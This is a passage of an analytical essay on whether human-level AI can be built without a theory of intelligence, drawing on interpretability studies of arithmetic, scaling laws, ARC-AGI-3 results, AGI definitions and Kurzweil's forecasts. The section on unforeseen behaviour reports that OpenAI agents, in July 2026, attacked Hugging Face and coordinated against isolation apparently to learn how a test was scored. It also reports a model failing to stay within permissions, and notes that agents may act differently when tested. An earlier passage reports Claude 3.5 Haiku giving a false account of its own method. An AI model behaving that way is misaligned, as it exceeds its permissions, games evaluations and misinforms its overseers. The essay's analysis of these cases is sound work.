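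The explanation also does not transfer automatically to other tasks. Nanda and colleagues found the rotations with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this approach is specific to modular addition. When researchers applied it to networks that multiply, they found waves of every frequency and concluded that these networks used a method that was harder to understand.

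*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used the wrong kind of wave. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 12. Once the researchers described each number by its exponent, the network's weights formed a simple pattern again. A network can look inscrutable only because nobody has found the right way to describe it, but finding the right description for this single operation took years.

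### Addition inside a language model

Nanda's network only added, but language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, and they use the same weights for everything else they do. A single unit often contributes to several unrelated tasks, so its function is hard to identify.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They replaced the units in its MLP layers with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The team could then trace how features influenced one another for a particular prompt.

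A trace of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing the real model's features. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

For 36 + 59, the trace shows two paths running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised table of one-digit sums to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. People memorise the same table at school, but the trace showed no sign of carrying the 1.

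The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation was wrong, because the trace for the longer conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and separately learned its actual method by training on many examples.

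The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Because of when the journal was founded, an article's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, which here gives 1995, and the model predicted that year correctly. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model could therefore use what it had learned about addition well beyond questions about sums. The team could not say exactly how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

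### Rotations or rules of thumb?

Two other teams studied arithmetic in openly available language models. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the teams described what they found very differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found rotations again. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59, for example, 36 is six tenths of a turn on the circle of 10, and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle of 100, 0.36 plus 0.59 of a turn ends at 95, the whole answer.

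To test this, the researchers gave a model the wrong first number, then replaced its internal record of that number with one calculated from their formula for the right number. Where this worked best in GPT-J, it shifted the output towards the right answer about 86 percent as much as inserting the model's own record of the right number did. They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it.

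In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at what single units respond to and found a "bag of heuristics". One unit is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other units raise the scores of other groups of answers. For 226 − 68, 158 gets the highest score because it belongs to more of these groups than any other answer. About 200 units (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers. The team matched 91 percent of the most important units to such a heuristic. They concluded that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor simply memorise answers.

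These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. A unit that responds to one part of the circle of 10 is active for answers with particular last digits, and one that responds to part of the circle of 100 is active for a range of answers. Such units look like rules of thumb when examined one by one and like rotations when examined together. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like patterns as part of a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods the models use.

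They still disagree about whether a single procedure organises the pieces. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models multiply sines and cosines, as in the worked example, but they could not isolate that step. The models' mistakes might help settle this, because rotations with some random error should produce different mistakes from an incomplete set of rules. In tests on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, but both teams did their main experiments only on problems that the models had answered correctly.

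### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say their traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The stand-in also copies the real model's attention patterns, so a trace can show what the model did with a piece of information but not why the model attended to it.

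Explaining a network is also slow. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort to explain a one-layer network that performs one operation, and they thought researchers would have to automate the analysis before applying it to large models.

Addition is also an unusually easy skill to explain, because researchers know in advance what a method of adding looks like. Nobody knows this for drafting a contract or choosing the next experiment. The Anthropic team did find that, in about half of the poems they examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. This is an impressive discovery about one kind of choice, but it is far from explaining how the model writes, let alone general ability.

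This had not fundamentally changed by 2026. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that interpreting networks with billions of weights "remains an unsolved problem". Anthropic had admitted of its own products, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Neel Nanda, who went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced in late 2025 that the team had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to more limited, practical goals.

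### Are networks really not understood?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think statements like Anthropic's are false. They call such statements a form of mysterianism, the belief that the mind is beyond human understanding, and consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply this idea to a machine that people designed. Engineers know how a network is put together, what it is for and what mathematical function it is meant to approximate. They cannot predict everything it will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, which nobody considers mysterious. Guest and colleagues think people who sell AI use the word "understanding" loosely to make their products seem more remarkable.

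Guest and colleagues are right that engineers know a great deal about networks, and that ignorance of a machine's workings is no evidence that it has a mind. But their list omits the method a network uses, which is what interpretability researchers are looking for. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions in the study of vision: what a system does, what method it uses, and what physical or mathematical parts carry out the method. Guest and colleagues answer the first and third. Gyges draws much the same boundary in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, saying that people understand the mathematics for making networks but mostly not how the networks accomplish what they do.

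Nanda's network shows that the middle question is a substantive one. Before anyone analysed the network, its makers knew the task, the training procedure, the value of every weight and the rules by which each part operates. They learned only from the analysis that it added by rotation. Rule 110, the procedure for colouring cells, is a more extreme example.

Guest and colleagues also suggest that what people don't understand is the data a network has stored, so their ignorance would be about the world and not the machine. That might be true of a network that had memorised a table, but it fits modular addition badly, because the network correctly answered thousands of sums that were not in its data. The Clock and Pizza methods also show that networks trained on the same task can solve it differently, so there must be more to know about them than their data.

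Part of the disagreement is about the word "mechanism". Guest and colleagues use it to mean the structure that engineers designed. Interpretability researchers often use a definition from the philosophy of science, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes from William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. By that definition, a mechanism performs a function through its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Someone who can list a network's units but cannot explain how they work together to add therefore knows only part of its mechanism.

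### What the experiments mean for the objection

Neither side of this dispute does much to support the strong version of the objection. If Guest and colleagues are right that engineers understand their networks, the understanding needed to build one is knowledge of its structure and training, which engineers have without any theory of intelligence. If they are wrong, engineers routinely build networks they don't understand. The proof Guest published with van Rooij gives her a separate reason to doubt that human-level AI is coming, but it does not depend on whether engineers understand networks.

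Nanda and his colleagues used their knowledge of addition only to supply correct answers, but a defender of the strong version could still object that they knew enough to write an addition program themselves. The developers of GPT-J did not even supply answers. They trained a model to predict text, and it learned to add. A stronger objection is that addition is one narrow skill, and experiments on arithmetic cannot rule out that general intelligence might require something training cannot find.

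These experiments do count against one reason for expecting delay, because the lack of an explanation did not hold up GPT-J's ability to add. GPT-J appeared in 2021, and the two studies of how it adds appeared in 2024 and 2025. If its developers had needed the explanation first, they would have waited at least three years for an incomplete account of two-digit sums. The practical version of the objection can still be true if progress without theory eventually becomes too expensive.

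The recognition version of the objection gains some support, because several quite different methods produce the same correct sums, as Roitblat would expect. Looking inside the network to see which method it uses partly solves this problem. That works for addition because people agree on what a general method of adding would look like, but they have no such agreement about intelligence.

These experiments strengthen the control version of the objection most. Developers cannot rely on a model to explain why it did something, since Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it did a simple sum. Tracing the computation is more reliable but works only some of the time. A wrong method does little harm in arithmetic because anyone can check the answer, but developers have no such check when they need to know how a model will behave in an untested situation.

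## Deployed systems: what training without a theory has produced

Since GPT-J, companies have trained networks on far more text and with far more computing power, and they now sell systems that write software, do legal assignments and work on open problems in mathematics. These systems are the closest anyone has come to human-level AI, so they are the best test of how far builders can get without a theory of intelligence.

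Ganguli (2026) writes in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that AI may transform society, yet "we hardly understand how it works". By his account, abilities in language and reasoning emerged in a "nonintuitive" way when engineers trained larger networks on more data. But the engineers knew how to run gradient descent across thousands of chips and which network designs learned well from text, and they had measured how a network improves with size.

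### Scaling laws

The best-known measurements come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained networks of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their measure of error, the loss, depends on the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability)

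A model that gives the right token a probability of 5 percent has a loss of about 3.0, and one that is certain and right has a loss of 0. When model size and data grew suitably together, the average loss fell smoothly with the computation used in training:

loss = constant × computation^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, equivalent to raising the probability given to the right token from 5 percent to 6.9 percent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. The returns are small, but the relation held while computation grew by a factor of about a hundred million.

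The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and roughly the same number of weights. Builders who did not know the best shape for a language network could therefore guess and give up little performance.

Developers can use such a law to estimate the loss of an expensive model from a series of cheap ones. Ganguli says the laws motivated enormous investments in computing and data, although a theoretical explanation of how loss depends on data has emerged only recently.

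For about two years, this led developers to build models too large for their data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with more computation to use most of it for larger models and relatively little for more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the mistake without a theory, by repeating the measurements more carefully. They found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text. It used about the same computation and did better on most tests.

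The law also has limits. Nobody can predict every next word, so the loss must level off above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the formula and treats the law as a "local empirical model" whose slope may vary with conditions. Researchers still rely on it. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) refitted the curves for standard language models and used them as a baseline for judging a rival design.

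The law predicts a model's loss but not the abilities people care about. An engineer who knows that the next model's loss will be 11 percent lower still doesn't know whether that model can find a flaw in a proof.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a broader conclusion in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, general methods that rely on search and learning overtake those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the contents of minds were far too complex to write in by hand, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine find that complexity itself.

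Sutton's lesson nearly reverses the objection's first premise, since in his examples the researchers who tried hardest to use their understanding of thought fell behind. But he chose the examples, so they have the same weakness as LeCun's list of inventions. People also had to come up with the ideas of search and learning.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, defines the scaling hypothesis as the view that intelligence is "just" simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Branwen was writing about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so.

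Branwen also suggested why larger networks might learn general skills. A network can at first reduce its loss by memorising phrases and superficial patterns. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough text and training, the simplest way to predict them is to do arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues later saw a small network replace memorised answers with a general method. This makes the hypothesis plausible for skills that appear often in the data, but gives less reason to expect networks to learn skills that rarely appear there.

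If the scaling hypothesis is right, the strong version of the objection is wrong. The improvement in language models since 2020 supports the hypothesis, but it was not a controlled experiment, because developers changed many other things while making their models larger.

### What people still had to design

One of those things was the network itself. Language models before 2017 mostly processed text one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of what came before. Transformers removed that bottleneck and made better use of large amounts of computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Design contributed a lot to that progress, even if some of the gain came from finding better ways to scale.

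A network trained only to predict text continues whatever someone types, which may not be what the person wants, so developers train it further. In one method, people rate its outputs, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Developers also pay experts to write example answers. For computer programs and some mathematical proofs, a machine can check the result, so developers can train the system without a person judging every attempt.

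People wrote nearly all the text that language models are trained on. Ganguli estimates that a modern model trains on around ten trillion words, while a person hears or reads about a hundred million. A child who was given only random sentences from the internet and told the next word each time would learn nothing useful. He thinks the difference comes partly from teaching, because adults choose what children learn and in what order, and children run their own experiments.

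Good design can also replace scale on a narrow task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights. It solved about 76 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. Training the network and producing the answers took just over four hours on one chip. The designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the network solved about 17 percent.

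All this counts against the view that scale alone is enough. It gives much less support to the strong version of the objection, because the designers' knowledge was about networks, data and puzzles, and they found much of it by trial and error. Cognizant's researchers had been trying to build a program to guide an evolutionary search. The program didn't work well, and the successful network was a supporting part they had made to test it.

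Even experts with a theory of what machines needed to learn could be pursuing a different approach from the one that worked. LeCun, for example, had spent at least ten years trying to make networks learn about the world by predicting video. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

Deployed systems give more support to the practical version of the objection. A language model needs about 100,000 times as many words as a person, and Ganguli estimates that training one takes about a million times as much power as a brain uses. Builders who understood how people learn might not need most of that data and power, but so far companies have been willing to pay for it.

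### What the systems can do

Scores rose quickly on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the research-level top tier, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of its problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores were less exact than they looked.

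METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and roughly three hours for GPT-5 in 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours. Failing half of all two-day assignments would be unacceptable in most jobs, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method has stalled.

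Both tests use work of a kind that appears in training data. ARC-AGI-3 tries to avoid this by putting a system into unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. The score for each level depends on how many actions the system used:

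score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a good human player needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25 percent for that level. A system can therefore score low either because it fails levels or because it takes too many actions to complete them.

The results also depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
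|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

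### Why the two scores differ

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the record gets long. At the same maximum effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the other, which also cost about a third less. (The 99.9 percent score came at a slightly lower effort setting.) The weights were identical, so the 36-point difference came entirely from how the software handled memory.

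A person who had to forget her reasoning after every move and rely on a few notes would also do badly. The higher score therefore seems a better guide to what the whole system can do, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a result that puzzled OpenAI, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI then turned on two general settings and got 38.3 percent, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody made them for the benchmark. The gap is a warning for anyone trying to recognise human-level AI, because in July a critic could have cited the lower score as proof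 that the model could not handle anything new.

Roitblat warned that a system's programmers may have done the reasoning credited to the system. This happened in an experiment with Duke University. Programmers wrote a harness for one known game, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on it. On an unfamiliar game, it scored 0.

Developers can also train for a type of test. Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the previous record, but Anthropic built it after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse on one game with an unusual combination of rules. Guanghan Ning, the researcher who made those games, thinks these results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, though they cannot show what data Anthropic used.

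### Rival definitions of human-level AI

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "we are now in the AGI era", or at least that it was not unreasonable to feel that way, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* adds that he expected people to look back on "about this time", and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed this within days.

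They could agree on every test result and still disagree, because AGI has several definitions. OpenAI describes it on its research pages as "a system that can solve human-level problems". By that standard, a system that solves research-level mathematics problems has a good claim to be AGI. ARC Prize sets a much higher standard: a system must be able to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A model that needs ten trillion words to learn a language doesn't meet the efficiency requirement, however well it writes. Until April 2026, a great deal of money could also have depended on the choice of definition, because an exclusivity clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was due to end when OpenAI reached AGI.

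In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty other researchers, including Marcus, proposed a definition with a score attached. In "A Definition of AGI", they call a system AGI if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took the components from a theory of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people. The definition gives equal weight to ten abilities:

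- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 scored a little under 60. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing long-term memories, because it retained nothing from a conversation unless other software saved it.

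Weighting the ten areas equally is convenient, but a high total could hide a crippling weakness. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90 percent but could not learn a job over several months. Memory also mattered in ARC-AGI-3, where preserving a model's reasoning during a game made a large difference, but remembering the last hundred moves is much easier than accumulating experience over years.

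LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he points out that people lose at chess to a $30 gadget. He says people use AGI to mean human-level AI, a system with all the capabilities of humans, and that there is "no question" machines will eventually match people in every domain. His own term, "advanced machine intelligence", covers the kind of intelligence found in animals as well as humans. He says present systems don't come close to that kind of intelligence in planning or understanding the physical world.

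### LeCun's and Marcus's reasons

LeCun gives three reasons why larger language models won't be enough. First, he says, they predict every detail of their input, which works for text because the number of possible words is limited, but not for video, where a model would have to predict every leaf and shadow. Second, a pure language model lacks a world model, an internal account of how an action would change a situation, so it cannot search through possible plans. Third, training by expert example gets "ridiculously expensive", since people can always ask a question that nobody prepared for.

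His alternative is a network that first converts its input into a simplified description and then predicts the next description instead of the next image. It learns both steps together and can leave out whatever it cannot predict. The designers have to prevent it from giving every input the same description, which would make prediction easy but useless.

Some of LeCun's criticism has lost force. In May 2026 The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described a case that fits it well. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but did not infer that it had to aim before pouring. Four months later, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact "symbolic world models", writing the rules in logical form and inventing a shorthand for planning its moves. On 96 percent of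 levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. LeCun could correctly answer that systems which generate many candidates and choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs", but then his objection no longer applies to the systems that companies sell.

His point about video and the physical world has held up better, although a system could be clumsy with objects and still do most intellectual work. Claude Opus 5 also showed weaknesses on private puzzle games, which fits his complaint about questions that systems haven't been prepared for.

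Marcus's central objection dates from the 1990s, when he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. A person given those examples would guess the rule "repeat it" and apply it to odd numbers too. The networks still ended their answers in 0 when given odd numbers. He concluded that networks generalise well to cases like those in training but badly beyond them, and that reliable reasoning needs symbols, the sort of variables and rules that ordinary programs use.

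The usual reply is that training on most of what people have written leaves fewer cases outside the data. GPT-6 Astra's use of logical rules in new games is a better reply, because it suggests that a trained network can learn to handle symbols. Marcus may take the same result as support. He argued in 2025 that systems which write and run computer code had already vindicated his case for combining networks with symbols. He has a point, but developers added those tools because they improved results, without a theory of how symbols work in the mind.

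Neither man is really defending the strong version. LeCun thinks the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and that the problem is "not a question of scaling up", but he proposes a different way to train a network. This supports a mild form of the practical version, in which the missing insights could take years.

### Does a test need a theory of intelligence?

People can check whether a machine can do a job without a theory of intelligence. An employer can give a system and an accountant the same accounts and compare the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports scores on tests of this kind, which use long projects from consulting, finance and design. These are a company's claims about its own product, but anyone with similar projects could check them. Such tests could identify human-level AI if they covered enough kinds of intellectual work, including new ones.

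Theory matters when testers want to draw a large conclusion from a small test. An IQ test takes an hour or two and predicts something about school and work because, in people, the abilities it measures tend to go with many others. Abilities don't go together in the same way in machines. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, remarks that a model able to tackle Erdős problems, which have defeated professional mathematicians, was failing at games most people could beat. Hendrycks and colleagues relied on correlations found in people, and these may not hold for such a system.

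Tests like ARC-AGI-3 also reflect an opinion about what intelligence is. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says that "true intelligence" means solving problems efficiently, and the scoring formula takes efficiency into account. Someone who cares only whether the work gets done could reasonably ignore efficiency. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is now preparing a fourth version to test whether systems can produce new ideas. Sceptics might complain that enthusiasts declare success too early, and enthusiasts might complain that the standard keeps changing, but testers can keep finding weaknesses in either case.

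The recognition version of the objection is therefore right that, without an agreed account of intelligence, people will argue about whether a borderline system has reached human level. That argument matters less as systems do more of the work people do, and the lack of an agreed definition did not delay any of the results so far.

### Behaviour that developers did not foresee

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence for the control version. In late June the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws but had not carried out a complete cyberattack on its own in tests. It cautioned that no evaluation can cover every real-world scenario, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). Within weeks, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700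 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI paused some of its development for two weeks.

OpenAI also had to make GPT-6 Astra before it could find out what the model could do. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. *Path to Astra* explains that, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. An engineer with a theory connecting training to abilities could have known this in advance. OpenAI released the model with limited access to its most dangerous functions.

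Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and had every weight, but this was not enough to make the model dependable on schedule. The case also shows that testing can work, since the company found the problem before any public release.

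### What testing and training can achieve

Developers have greatly improved how networks behave without explaining what happens inside them. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The smaller model contained less knowledge but was more likely to do what people asked.

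Testing has become more systematic too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards. It used programs to search for prompts that would defeat them across many situations, and hired people to try tricks the programs might miss. The company says this exposed patterns of failure earlier and let it fix them faster. It also added filters and monitoring outside the model, which can stop a harmful answer regardless of how the model produced it.

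These methods are better at making failures rare than at ruling them out. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will overstep about 100 times a day. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which Yudkowsky doubted in 2008. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently.

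People accept a low failure rate in many products, including medicines and cars, whose makers also depend heavily on testing. A low rate is less reassuring for a system that can break into well-protected computers, because one failure could do great harm.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the company had solved the permissions problem by then, the solution took little more than two months and probably came mostly from more testing and training. The company has also begun to let outsiders examine its models more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations that will examine the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, including METR and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

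## Forecast records and expert surveys

A forecast about AI usually has a date and a reason, and either can be right without the other. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and their critics all have short track records, because their most important predictions are for 2029 or later.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil says that 86 percent of his predictions come true, according to RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). The figure comes from his own 2010 review of 147 predictions he had made for 2009, in which he judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct.

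Other graders have been less generous. Volunteers who scored the 2009 predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) judged about half of them right and half wrong. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded the book's predictions for 2019, which the organiser had split into 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide on the other 10 percent. Most of the five statements that every grader called false were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes.

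Some of the gap between Kurzweil and his graders comes from wording. The discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the earlier grading, notes that a charitable reader will accept a vague prediction that a strict reader rejects. Misunderstandings also tend to count against him, because a misread prediction is more likely to be false than true. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* likewise complains that his predictions are hard to score. A percentage score also gives every prediction the same weight. The graders gave their highest mark to his prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, but getting that right is not evidence that he can forecast AI.

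Kurzweil's predictions about AI itself are more useful here. In 1999 he wrote that by 2019 most computation would go to neural networks and evolutionary algorithms. He also expected that scientists would be starting to understand the brain's methods and applying them to these networks, that engineers would wire the networks by a process resembling evolution, and that circuits made of carbon nanotubes would be common. He was right about neural networks, which had become the leading method in AI by 2019, but mostly wrong about how people would build them. Developers trained them by gradient descent on silicon chips and took very little from brain scans.

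Two of Kurzweil's other predictions show how a forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. He expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but arguably true in 2020, because a pandemic had closed schools and offices. Someone grading them in 2020 could have marked both correct, although the technology had hardly changed.

Some readers think Kurzweil predicts the right events but about ten years too early, and others think events take twice as long as he expects. These rules would move his 1999 forecast from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. There is little reason to rely on either rule, since AI may not be late by the same amount as virtual reality.

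### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with people and machines and try to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor, 2002, *Bet 1*).

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee of three people, one representing each side and one neutral, appoints three judges and three human contestants. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

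- At least two of the three judges must conclude that it is human.
- The judges rank the four contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A computer can therefore convince two judges and still fail if the judges find most of the people more human than it. The rules call for at least three such trials but do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

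Kapor's case included a version of the objection that nobody understands intelligence. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) described the brain's architecture and its interaction with hormones as "still virtually unknown", and doubted that information processing was enough to explain conscious thought. But his best argument was that a machine that learned by reading would lack people's tacit knowledge, and a clever judge could expose the gap. He argued that people, who have bodies and emotions, learn mainly from experience and never put most of what they learn this way into words. Kapor could imagine a machine winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which he thought depended on recalling facts, and an IBM computer did so in 2011.

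Kurzweil expected engineers to build the machine on principles learned from the brain, then educate it by having it read all human literature and millions of websites. Developers have since trained systems on vast amounts of text without first learning those principles. He also argued that no collection of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed Turing test. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, he answered Kapor's point about consciousness by saying that the test measures performance, so a machine needs only the practical side of self-awareness, such as an ability to model itself and other people.

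### Turing tests since 2025

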